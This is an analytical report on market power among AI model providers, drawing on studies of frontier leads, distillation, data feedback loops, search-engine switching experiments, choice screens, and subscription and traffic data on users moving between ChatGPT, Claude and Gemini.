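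A model 90% as good as the leader's may be enough for most users. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and freely available ones can't. Those tasks could be a small market and still matter a great deal for power if they included, for example, breaking into well-defended computer systems.

Following also gets more expensive as the leader spends more. If the leader's spending continues to triple each year, a follower that stays six months behind will always spend about a third of what the leader is spending at the time, so its own bill will triple each year too. Matching today's $1 billion model in six months costs $595 million, but matching the $27 billion model that the leader trains three years from now would cost about $16 billion. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth in training costs to slow eventually, because no sector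 can outgrow the whole economy for long. Until then, fewer organisations may be able to afford to follow closely, even though following remains much cheaper than leading.

### Copying from the leader's answers

Followers can also save money by sending questions to a rival's model and training their own on the answers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of Alpaca, an open-source model whose developers trained it on the outputs of closed models.

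The answers can be very cheap. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments about as long as a syllable) of text from GPT-4o, according to Korinek and Vipra. At that price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $10,000. The copier still needs a trained model to start from and computing power to train it further, but using the answers saves some of the work of finding or writing good examples.

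A rival needs access to the leader's model to copy it, and the leader can refuse to sell to suspected copiers, delay a release, or keep its best model for its own use. Estimates of how fast rivals catch up may include some benefit from copying, so a leader that withheld its models might stay ahead longer than past experience suggests. But a leader that depends on sales may be unwilling to give up the revenue.

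### How often the lead changes

So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of language-model capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The technology news site The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

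This is good evidence that no single model has built a lead that others couldn't overcome. It is weaker evidence about companies, because it counts models, and a company can replace its own model at the top. The number of changes also doesn't show how many companies can take the lead. Goldstein and Salib count three firms at the frontier, or perhaps three and a half.

An index of released models will understate the leaders' advantage if they hold better models back. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after another company's model had taken first place in the ranking by users. OpenAI may have had a better model ready, or it may have worked hard under pressure.

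Even so, new competitors have caught up faster than some economists expected. In September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead, Vipra and Korinek found that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. By November 2024 they reported that 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Vipra and Korinek took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders.

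They still thought the market could become concentrated, partly because a company with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster. If that effect became strong enough, rivals might never catch up with a company that was seven weeks ahead.

### Whether users' data protect the leader

The other main argument for a lasting lead is based on a data feedback loop, in which more users give a provider more data, the data improve its product, and the better product attracts more users. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (Werbach, 2020) described this process in digital markets before chatbots became popular and argued that it makes traditional antitrust remedies less suitable. Narechania and Sitaraman think the loop gives the first application in a market an advantage that could be decisive, because that application gets recent data from real customers before any competitor does.

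Whether the loop protects the leader depends on how quickly extra data become less useful. Korinek and Vipra report the economist Joshua Gans's finding that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if this happens quickly enough. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans compares a start-up to a student with outdated textbooks who catches up with richer classmates through an active study group.

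Suppose the leader has data from 100 million conversations, a rival has data from 10 million, and both increase their data by half. If quality is the square root of the number of conversations in millions, the leader rises from 10 to 12.2 and the rival from 3.2 to 3.9, so the gap widens. Now suppose quality approaches a ceiling of 100, following the formula 100 × D/(D + 10), where D is the number of conversations in millions. The leader rises from 91 to 94 and the rival from 50 to 60, so the gap narrows even though the leader collected ten times as much new data.

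Goldstein and Salib believe that the returns to users' data diminish quickly and may become negative. They cite OpenAI's problems in 2025 with a model that flattered people as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model less useful. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law journal article, also finds that competition authorities have overstated the danger of monopoly through control of data.

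Their stronger argument is that users' data are no longer central to progress. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check the answers without help from users. Developers need good problems, virtual environments where the model can work on them, and reliable ways to score the results. A rival can build all of these without customers.

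Narechania and Sitaraman, however, list reinforcement learning among the methods that could strengthen the feedback loop. Both views are possible because a model can learn in virtual environments built by engineers or from its work for real customers. Customers' data could become more important as AI agents take on longer tasks. A chatbot conversation often ends without showing whether the answer was right, whereas an agent that repairs software or arranges a refund leaves a record of what it tried and whether it worked, which is closer to what reinforcement learning requires. The provider with the most agents in use would collect the most records of unusual failures, which engineers might not think to include in a virtual environment.

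Goldstein and Salib consider a related case, in which a model learns an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's actions. They doubt that the person would be a user in the ordinary sense, since the AI company might have to pay for the lessons. They also suspect that well-designed rewards would be scarcer than raw data. They don't rule out that a lack of user data could again limit progress, but they consider the present evidence weak.

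Whether rivals can keep up depends in large part on who may keep the records an AI agent creates while working for a customer. Korinek and Vipra observe that a company adapting a model to its business usually already has the relevant data, such as a hospital's treatment records. If the company keeps control of what the agent adds to that data, it can use the data to train a rival's model. But if the provider keeps the new records, the customer's work helps strengthen a provider it might want to leave.

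### The benefits of some market power

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may be good for users. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize and, in Goldstein and Salib's account, found that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. Patents work on the same principle, by giving inventors a temporary monopoly. In AI, the leader might earn high profits for a few months until followers offer something similar for less, and then have to innovate again.

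They therefore advise governments not to regulate AI companies like utilities, at least for now. They fear that officials who set prices and quality standards would have to guess which technical approach will succeed, when even leading researchers disagree. Narechania and Sitaraman think waiting is risky because companies will use the time to entrench their economic and political power. They favour early measures such as publicly provided alternatives and rules requiring interoperability and equal treatment of customers.

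The disagreement is partly about which kind of power matters. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which world output reaches $672 trillion in 2045 and four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each company has revenue of $10 trillion a year but a profit margin of only 1%, because rivals and followers keep prices down. The companies have no market power, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as immensely powerful.

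Their essay covers only the market for general-purpose models and deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing. They concede that those markets look considerably more concentrated, and take no position on whether the dominant firms there will stay dominant. Narechania and Sitaraman see those markets as a large part of the problem. They argue that freely available models do little to change this, because a developer who uses one to serve many customers may still have to rent computers from a dominant cloud company.

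## Experiments on switching in search and browsers

People may not switch to a rival even when it is good and cheap. Search engines help show why, because they are free and a rival is one click away, yet Google still handles about 90% of the world's searches. Price can't explain that, so researchers have tested other explanations by asking people to choose again, changing their defaults and paying them to switch.

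### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these experiments, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They considered several reasons why people might stay with Google. Google may be better than Microsoft's Bing, its main competitor. Changing a browser's default search engine may be too much trouble, or people may never think about it. They may also believe Bing is worse than it is.

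In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a computer. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who kept it for two months and met the study's other conditions. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups. They showed the control group how to change bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. They asked the Active Choice group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. They offered the Default Change group $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone. They offered the Switch Bonus group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again.

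| Group of Google users | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share at the end, whole group | Bing's share at the end, people who took the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | about 1% | no offer |
| Active Choice | no payment | 2.5% | no offer |
| Default Change | 73% | about 40% | 46% |
| Switch Bonus | 60% | 22% | 35% |

Few people switched search engines when asked to choose one. Only 1.2% of Google users in the Active Choice group picked Bing, so most of the others either preferred Google or thought they did. Bing users were more likely to switch, with 14% picking Google. A law that made everyone choose could therefore help the market leader if some people use a smaller rival only because it came with their computer.

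The Switch Bonus group showed that many Google users had misjudged Bing. After two weeks, a third of those who had switched for money chose to keep Bing. When the researchers later asked some of them why, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. In an earlier experiment, which Omar Vasquez Duque described for Competition Policy International, people's opinion of Bing also improved with use. Their opinion of Yahoo did not clearly improve, although Yahoo had the same search algorithm as Bing, so the search results alone can't explain what people thought of each service.

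More people in the Default Change group stayed with Bing, even though they had been paid to use it for only two days. Nobody had prompted them to choose again. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it.

When offered $1, enough people switched to give Bing a 31% share for two weeks. The share was 64% for $10 and only 74% for $25. This gives some support to the idea that users' ability to leave restrains a provider, since many would leave for a small reward. But they needed an explicit offer to switch, and about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25.

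### Separating the causes

Allcott and colleagues used the differences between the groups to estimate how much each cause mattered. In their model, the share of users who leave the default is

(1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider their default, q is how much better people believe the rival is (negative if they think it is worse), and c is the cost of switching, spread over time. S(x) is the share of people whose personal attachment to the default is smaller than x.

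The researchers guided the Active Choice group through switching but not the control group, so comparing the two gives the switching cost. It is only 0.4 cents per two weeks, so the cost of moving, which is central to the theory of lock-in, hardly matters here. The Switch Bonus group had to choose again and the Default Change group did not, so comparing them gives the share who never reconsider, which is 34%. Comparing Switch Bonus with Active Choice gives the effect of experience. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have needed $3.20 to use it for two weeks. Afterwards, the amount was $2.99. The 21-cent change is small, but it affects many people because so many are close to indifferent.

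The model then predicts Bing's share among Chrome users under different conditions:

| | People keep their present beliefs about Bing | People know how good Bing is |
|---|---|---|
| Some never reconsider | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 2.7% | 18.0% |

If all Chrome users knew how good Bing was, 18% would prefer it, but 34% never reconsider their choice of search engine, so only about 12% (0.66 × 18%) would use it. Correcting people's beliefs has a much larger effect than making them choose. Even without any of these obstacles, 82% of Chrome users would stay with Google because they like it better. Bing's share of the whole American desktop market, including Edge, would then rise from 11% to 24%.

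These results suggest that a default protects Google mainly by keeping people from trying other search engines. Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule under which every browser starts with Bing and asks users to choose after two weeks. Google's share fell by 15 percentage points, and users were no worse off on average. Making Bing the permanent default cut Google's share by 39 points, but it cost users the equivalent of $73 per person per year because many who strongly preferred Google never switched back.

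The study also addresses the argument that data from users protect a leader's position. Using Bing's records of 43,991 new search terms, the researchers estimated that having all of Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulations, giving Bing the data barely changed market shares. They regard this part as more speculative. It also concerns search data, which may be less useful than records of AI agents at work.

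### When the service gets worse

The extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some people who had accepted $10 to use Bing, so the least relevant links came first. These people rated Bing lower than others did and clicked the top link much less often. Yet after the payments ended, Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. The difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points.

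This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether users punish a provider for treating them badly, and it suggests that their response may be weak. Allcott and colleagues also cite a US court's account of Google's internal experiments, which suggested that Google could make its search engine considerably worse without losing much revenue.

But people had been using Bing for only two weeks, and before trying it, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones. People might react more strongly if a service they trusted suddenly got worse.

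### Choice screens on phones and computers

Several governments have tried to weaken the effect of defaults by requiring a choice screen, which asks people to pick a browser or search engine. Microsoft began showing one to European users of Internet Explorer in 2010, to settle a competition case. Vasquez Duque (2023), in *Active Choice vs. Inertia?*, found that the screen did little to reduce Internet Explorer's share, which was falling mainly because of competitors such as Chrome. In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026), he complains that competition specialists simply assumed for more than ten years that the screen had worked, and that European authorities later used the same remedy for Android phones.

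Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured how Google's share of searches changed after governments intervened in the European Economic Area (EEA), Russia and Turkey. Its share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

In the EEA, only people setting up a new Android device saw the choice screen, whereas in Russia all Android users saw one. The Russian screen offered Yandex, a local search engine that could compete with Google on quality. In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) estimated that showing the European screen on every Android device would have lowered Google's share by about 3 percentage points. That is more than the actual decline in the EEA but much less than the decline in Russia, which suggests that a strong local rival also mattered.

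Decarolis and colleagues report in an online appendix that Google's share did not fall in response to a change in which rivals appeared on the European choice screen. At first, search engines had to win an auction to get a place. From September 2021, the five most popular appeared for free, so people were more likely to see Google's largest local competitor.

Turkey's competition authority instead ordered Google to drop contract terms that required phone makers to install its search engine as the default. Huawei soon made Yandex the default in the browser and home-screen search bar of phones that used its own mobile services. Google lost share there because a manufacturer changed supplier, without users having to do anything. Huawei also kept the power to change the default again, and later switched to its own Petal Search, which appears to have drawn its results from Bing from late 2023.

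The strongest evidence for choice screens comes from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has required iPhones and Android phones to show browser choice screens since March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android.

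Akesson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how many people saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, and later stopped letting them postpone the choice. It also began replacing Safari with the chosen browser in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed the screen mostly on new or reset devices, and usually left Chrome in that row whatever the user had picked. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by between 33% and 68% among Android users who saw the screen.

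These figures conflict less with the European search results than they appear to, because the browser study measures growth in a small product, while the search study measures the loss to a dominant one. If a browser with 1% of users grew by 113%, and all its new users came from a leader with 90%, the leader would still have about 89%. Such growth could save a struggling rival without reducing the leader's power much.

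Akesson and colleagues had no data on other browsers, so they could not tell which ones lost users to Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven authors. Mozilla's own post, *Six Million Selections Later*, reports how many times people have picked Firefox on these screens, but some of those people might have installed it anyway. The study by Akesson and colleagues is much better evidence of the screens' effect because it includes a comparison with countries outside the EU.

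People may also go out of their way to keep using a product they like. In January 2024, Google removed clickable maps and direct links to Google Maps from its search results in the EU. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* finds that searches for maps and for Google Maps then rose by more than 21%. Some users apparently just took an extra step to reach Google Maps.

### What carries over to AI assistants

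No published experiment appears to have changed people's default AI assistant, or removed its stored history of them, and then tracked which assistant they used. The closest is *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered plan to have about 5,000 Americans each make ten choices among hypothetical assistants. Half would also see a public-sector assistant. Such an experiment can show which features people value, but not whether they would actually switch.

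The top models are nearly tied in the ranking from blind comparisons that Korinek and Vipra discuss, which suggests that many people could switch without losing much. But blind tests remove the brand, the default and the stored history, which are most likely to keep people from switching.

Defaults probably influence people's choice of AI assistant much as they influence their choice of search engine. A phone or an office program can come with an assistant installed, and people who never reconsider their search engine may not reconsider their assistant either. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025), in *preset defaults*, expect companies that control such entry points to steer users towards particular chatbots, as they already do with search engines. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, 37% of people who used a phone's built-in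 AI assistant used Google Assistant. PYMNTS attributes this to Google Assistant's years as the default on Android, but a survey can't show what these people would have used if their phones had come with a different assistant.

Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop search, and probably few computers managed by employers, so defaults could have a larger effect on phones and at work than they found. An employee may not be allowed to change the assistant in her office software. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment with 15 conditions that changes default search engines on iPhones as well as computers. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote about it.

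The finding about misjudged quality may carry over less well to AI, because it depends on people never having tried the rival, and anyone who already uses two chatbots has tried both. But people don't necessarily use a second service just because it's free. Google users in the experiment did about 98% of their searches on Google, though Bing was also free. People's knowledge of a rival also goes out of date faster in AI. Allcott and colleagues assume that quality stays constant and that two weeks' experience is enough to judge it, but a chatbot that someone rejected a year ago may have changed completely since then.

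Differences in quality should be easier to see when an assistant writes a program that fails than when a search engine puts the best link third. But users may blame themselves for poor results. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, some participants rewrote their requests instead of trying another model. One participant kept using Google's Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew about his interest in birds, and teaching another model would take too much effort. The cost of switching search engines, less than a cent, is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to leave an assistant with a long memory of its user.

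### Political abuse

None of these experiments gave people a political reason to leave. People who put up with badly ordered search results might still abandon a provider that helped a government silence its critics. They might also never find out, or disapprove and stay. Researchers could test part of this by slanting an assistant's answers on a harmless subject and recording who noticed and who left, but anger at a real abuse of power would be hard to reproduce.

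The participants also switched individually, while the people around them carried on as usual. Allcott and colleagues do not account for word of mouth, which could lead more people to switch, or for changes companies might make to keep their users. In a political scandal, millions of people could hear the same news on the same day and urge one another to leave, while the provider apologised, cut its prices or made its service harder to quit.

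## Market data: how consumers and firms choose AI providers

Payment and traffic records can partly make up for the lack of experiments on AI assistants. They show how long people keep a subscription, how many pay for a second service, and what happens when a better model comes out, but they rarely show why people leave a service.

### American card payments

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. They identified subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from the payment descriptions. They limited the main analysis to months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that they were seeing that person's main card. That leaves 82 million people, according to Market Business News'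 *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four providers' services. 2.4% paid OpenAI, and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all paying customers had plans costing $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as those 55 and older, and people earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000.

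Egan and colleagues infer that these customers can leave easily. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying it a year later, a smaller share than for many other subscriptions. Switching increased when a major new model came out. Many people also paid for two or more services at once, though this became less common as each service did more.

In their demand model, less multihoming goes with more competition. The value of having two services is v₁ + v₂ + Γ, where v₁ and v₂ are what each is worth alone and Γ is what a person gains or loses by combining them. Suppose someone would pay $35 a month for ChatGPT alone and $35 for Claude alone, and each costs $20. If the two do mostly different things, Γ might be −$5. Having both is then worth $65, so the second service adds $30 and she buys it. If each comes to do most of what the other does, Γ might fall to −$25. The second service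 then adds only $10, so she cancels one. She has fewer subscriptions, but a small price rise by the provider she kept would make her switch to the other.

People may also pay for both because they value AI highly. Egan and colleagues follow the same consumers over time, which helps them separate this general taste for AI from a real benefit of combining services. They find that people differ a great deal in how much they value AI but much less in which provider they prefer. Customers are very sensitive to price and increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Egan and colleagues therefore expect competition to hold prices down and leave customers with much of the benefit.

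They make an exception for a provider that reaches a level of quality its rivals can't match. Customers who now readily switch to a better model would then have a strong reason to stay. So the forecast depends on rivals keeping up, which a study of customers can't establish.

When fewer people subscribe to two assistants, fewer have an alternative they have already tried. Those without one may underestimate the other assistants, as many Google users underestimated Bing, although free versions make it easier to check.

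The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its data come from the payments company Fiserv, where Yao, one of the researchers, is a paid adviser. Yao and Egan also sit unpaid on its advisory council. According to Market Business News, Yao says Fiserv did not direct the study. A bigger reason for caution is that early paying customers are younger and richer than average and, unlike users of free assistants, get a monthly charge that reminds them to reconsider.

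### How fast subscribers leave

If the same share of subscribers leaves every month, the monthly loss is 1 − r^(1/12), where r is the share who remain after a year. A provider that keeps 20% of its subscribers for a year loses about 13% a month, and one that keeps 45% loses about 6%. Out of 1,000 subscribers, the first provider would have about 450 left after six months and the second about 670.

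Other measurements give quite different rates. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports data from PNC Bank in which the average subscription lasts seven months. PNC takes this as evidence that subscriptions are "getting stickier". But if the monthly loss is constant, the average subscription lasts one month divided by that loss, so seven months implies a loss of about 14% a month. (If PNC's average includes subscriptions that are still running, the true loss is lower.)

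Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3*, also based on card data, finds much more loyalty to ChatGPT, with 74% of paying customers remaining after nine months, compared with 20% to 40% for most other AI tools. YipitData used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Among those who did not also pay for Claude, 80.4% still subscribed six months later.

| Source | Customers measured | Reported figure | Monthly loss, if constant |
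|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | Four providers' customers | 20% to 45% remain after 12 months | 6% to 13% |
| CBS News, from PNC | All AI subscriptions | Seven months on average | about 14% |
| Earnest Analytics | ChatGPT customers | 74% remain after 9 months | 3.3% |
| YipitData | People paying for ChatGPT but not Claude | 80.4% remain after 6 months | 3.6% |

The figures probably differ partly because the sources follow different groups of customers. YipitData started with everyone who was subscribed on one day, including many long-time subscribers. A study that follows new customers from their first payment also includes people who only wanted to try the service for a month. Card records may also count people as lost when they have only changed how they pay. The true rate for ChatGPT is therefore uncertain, but even at the lowest rate in the table, a third of its subscribers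 would leave within a year.

Subscribers who cancel may stop using AI or return to the free version of the same assistant, where the provider can still show them advertisements, instead of joining a competitor. *Who Pays for AI?*, a British study described in University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*, used anonymised bank and card records, from 14.2 million accounts according to Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial* (2026). It found that about a fifth of Claude's new subscribers had previously paid for ChatGPT and cancelled, while the rest had never paid for ChatGPT or were still paying for it. Of those who bought ChatGPT Go, a plan priced at £7 to £8 a month, 70.2% had never paid for AI before.

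Infobae reports that new subscriptions in Britain rose 39.5% around major Anthropic releases, compared with 10% in a randomly chosen period. This agrees with the American finding that people switch when models improve, though the advertising and press coverage that come with a release could account for some of the rise.

People who pay for two AI services often keep one when they cancel the other. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. Since 72.5% still had ChatGPT, about two-thirds must have kept both, and about 3% had neither. So roughly nine in ten of those who dropped ChatGPT still paid for Claude. A user boycott and new model releases both happened during these months, and receipts can't show which of them mattered. But the numbers fit the theory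 that multihoming, or using more than one provider, makes it easier to leave one.

### ChatGPT's falling share

ChatGPT's share of chatbot use has fallen on most measures since the start of 2025. The size of the drop depends on what is counted.

The longest series comes from the analytics company Similarweb, which estimates visits to chatbots' websites. Similarweb combines a panel of users with data from partners and internet providers, automated web crawlers and direct measurements from some sites, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*. The series leaves out phone apps and AI built into other products. Its figures for January 2025 and January 2026 are in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*. Figures for the following spring are in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to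 54% in one year*, and figures for October 2025 and September 2026 are in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

Fortune (2026) and Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* report phone app figures from the data company Apptopia. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon* cites data from Sensor Tower, a similar company, showing ChatGPT with less than half of the assistant market for the first time. The British study measures money paid directly to providers and excludes app store purchases.

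| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, Similarweb | January 2025 | 86% | 5% | not reported |
| | October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 2.0% |
| | April 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | nearly 8% |
| | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| App market share, Apptopia | January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% | not reported |
| | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not reported |
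| Daily app users, Apptopia | January 2026 | 41.8% | not reported | 1.4% |
| | September 2026 | 30.7% | not reported | 14.9% |
| Assistant market, Sensor Tower | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Direct payments, Britain | December 2025 | 73.5% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| | July 2026 | 52.5% | 5.1% | 29.4% |

One recent analysis contradicts all of these. The marketing agency Graphite put ChatGPT's share at 81.4% for July to September 2026, with Claude at 6.8% and Gemini at 5%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Graphite also used Similarweb's data, but counted visits to apps as well as websites. It found 61.35 billion visits to ChatGPT in September, compared with 5.9 billion through browsers alone, so about nine-tenths of its total must come from apps.

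Graphite's method seems to miss much of Gemini's use. If 61.35 billion visits are about 81.4% of the total, then Gemini's 5% is about 3.8 billion. Browser visits make up 2.6 billion of those, leaving 1.2 billion for the app. Google's app had more than 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, so each would have opened it fewer than two times a month, which is hard to believe. The count may be low because people often reach Gemini through their phone's software without opening the app. Graphite's number still shows how often people return to ChatGPT, which website counts understate.

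A provider can lose share without losing users. ChatGPT's share fell between January and September 2026 even though its website visits rose slightly, from 5.7 billion to 5.9 billion a month, because its rivals grew much faster. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The study found that big product launches coincided with growth of the whole category and that the leading services took few users directly from one another.

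This can be consistent with the American card data, in which new releases make customers switch. People can download a free app at no cost and keep the old one, but paying for both costs $40 a month. In Apptopia data reported by Big Technology, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, which suggests that they had started using Claude but mostly had not left ChatGPT.

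### How much of the shift went to Google

Between January 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by 21.5 percentage points and Gemini's rose by 16.5. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Gemini gained 11.4 points and Claude gained 7.3, so Gemini accounted for about 60% of their combined gain from ChatGPT and the smaller services.

Google also runs the dominant search engine and Android, and The Decoder thinks it is almost certainly using both to steer people to Gemini. *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*, another Decoder report, mentions Android notifications that send search queries into Gemini chats. People who come to Gemini this way have not really compared it with another assistant and preferred it.

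Gemini also got better, and its growth coincided with the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025. Traffic data can't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of distribution. Microsoft's Copilot comes with Windows and Office but had only 1.5% of website visits in September 2026, which suggests that distribution alone is not enough. But the comparison is weak, because people mostly use Copilot inside those programs and Similarweb doesn't count that use. Gemini's share also fell from 26.7% to 25.0% between April and September 2026, while Google still had all its distribution advantages.

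In Britain, Gemini's share of direct spending fell slightly while Claude's quadrupled. About a quarter of Claude's gain came from more expensive plans and the rest from new subscribers. These shares exclude people who subscribe through an app store, so they could miss some of Gemini's customers on Android. Still, the contrast suggests that Google's growth was mainly in free use, where defaults and reminders matter most, and that people spending their own money more often chose a company without a phone operating system or a search engine.

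The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), treats all these gains alike. It is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. Similarweb's shares give an HHI of about 5,400 for October 2025 and 3,900 for September 2026. The market went from slightly more concentrated than a market of two equal firms to about midway between that and a market of three. But this index covers only chatbots, so it falls when someone moves from ChatGPT to Gemini, even though that person may now depend on Google for their phone, searches and assistant.

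### Whether people keep a second assistant

Estimates of how many AI tools ordinary users use differ even more than estimates of market share. More than 80% of users actively use just one chatbot and another 10% use two, according to the Apptopia data in Big Technology. PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms* reports that the average American user relies on two or three AI tools.

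A survey by Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission is consistent with PYMNTS's findings. In May 2026 the commission questioned 1,079 adults who had used generative AI in the previous six months (聯合新聞網, *公平會調查AI消費行為 逾5成民眾曾使用…近4成已付費訂閱*). Asked which tools they used most often, with multiple answers allowed, 87.9% named ChatGPT and 67.8% named Gemini, so at least 55.7% named both.

These results may all be right. An app tracker that measures active use will miss a chatbot that someone opens in a browser now and then, but a survey will count it. Occasional use may be enough to limit a provider's power, because a person who opens Gemini once a month already has an account and knows that it works.

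The Taiwanese survey also asked people what they would do if their provider treated them worse. Of those who paid, 76.3% said they would accept a 10% price rise, and the other 23.7% would move to another paid service, drop to a free version or cancel. Losing nearly a quarter of its paying customers would be expensive for a provider, even though the share who would stay may suggest lock-in. A provider with 100 customers paying $20 a month takes in $2,000. If it raised the price to $22 and kept 76.3 of them, it would take in $1,679. The price rise would increase its profit only if serving each customer cost more than about $13.60 a month.

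When users of free versions were asked how they would respond to a decline in quality, such as slower answers or a lower limit on use, 76.7% said they would switch to another free tool and 15.5% said they would pay for a better version. These answers probably overstate how many would leave. When Allcott and colleagues secretly put the worst search results first, they found no clear increase in the number of people who left. The survey respondents, by contrast, were told that the service had got worse and asked how they would react. A quarter of them also said they had chosen their tool because it was the first they had tried and they were used to it.

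### How companies divide their spending

Consumers bring in about 20% of Anthropic's revenue, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. Anthropic could therefore lose far more revenue if its business customers left than if its consumers did, though switching providers is usually harder for businesses.

Even so, some companies move a lot of money quickly. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports an analysis by OpenRouter, a start-up that gives developers access to many companies' models through one service. The analysis covered spending by about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic and OpenAI tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two providers fell from three-quarters at the beginning of 2026 to roughly half by September.

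Data from Ramp, a finance start-up with 70,000 business customers, show a smaller gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-September those customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of the week.

Cost was one reason for the changes. Companies found that they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and OpenAI released cheaper ones over the summer. Some firms also turned to inexpensive Chinese open-weight models. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software company Reevo, said it was moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI partly to save money and partly to depend less on any one developer. His second reason comes close to what the case for exit requires, because Reevo was guarding against a provider's future power over it as well as responding to price.

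In the theoretical model by Xu and colleagues, experience with one AI model can tie a company to it. The OpenRouter figures suggest that this tie is weak for many of the companies measured. But if those companies already used both providers, they were only shifting work between them, which is much easier than connecting a second provider for the first time.

The samples also over-represent firms that switch easily. OpenRouter says its data mostly represent start-ups built around AI, along with some older technology companies and large enterprises, and Ramp's customers tend to be fast-growing and keen on technology. Any company that uses OpenRouter has chosen a product that makes it easier to switch models. Neither firm's data provide much evidence about a hospital or a tax office that signed a long contract with one supplier and trained thousands of employees to use its assistant.

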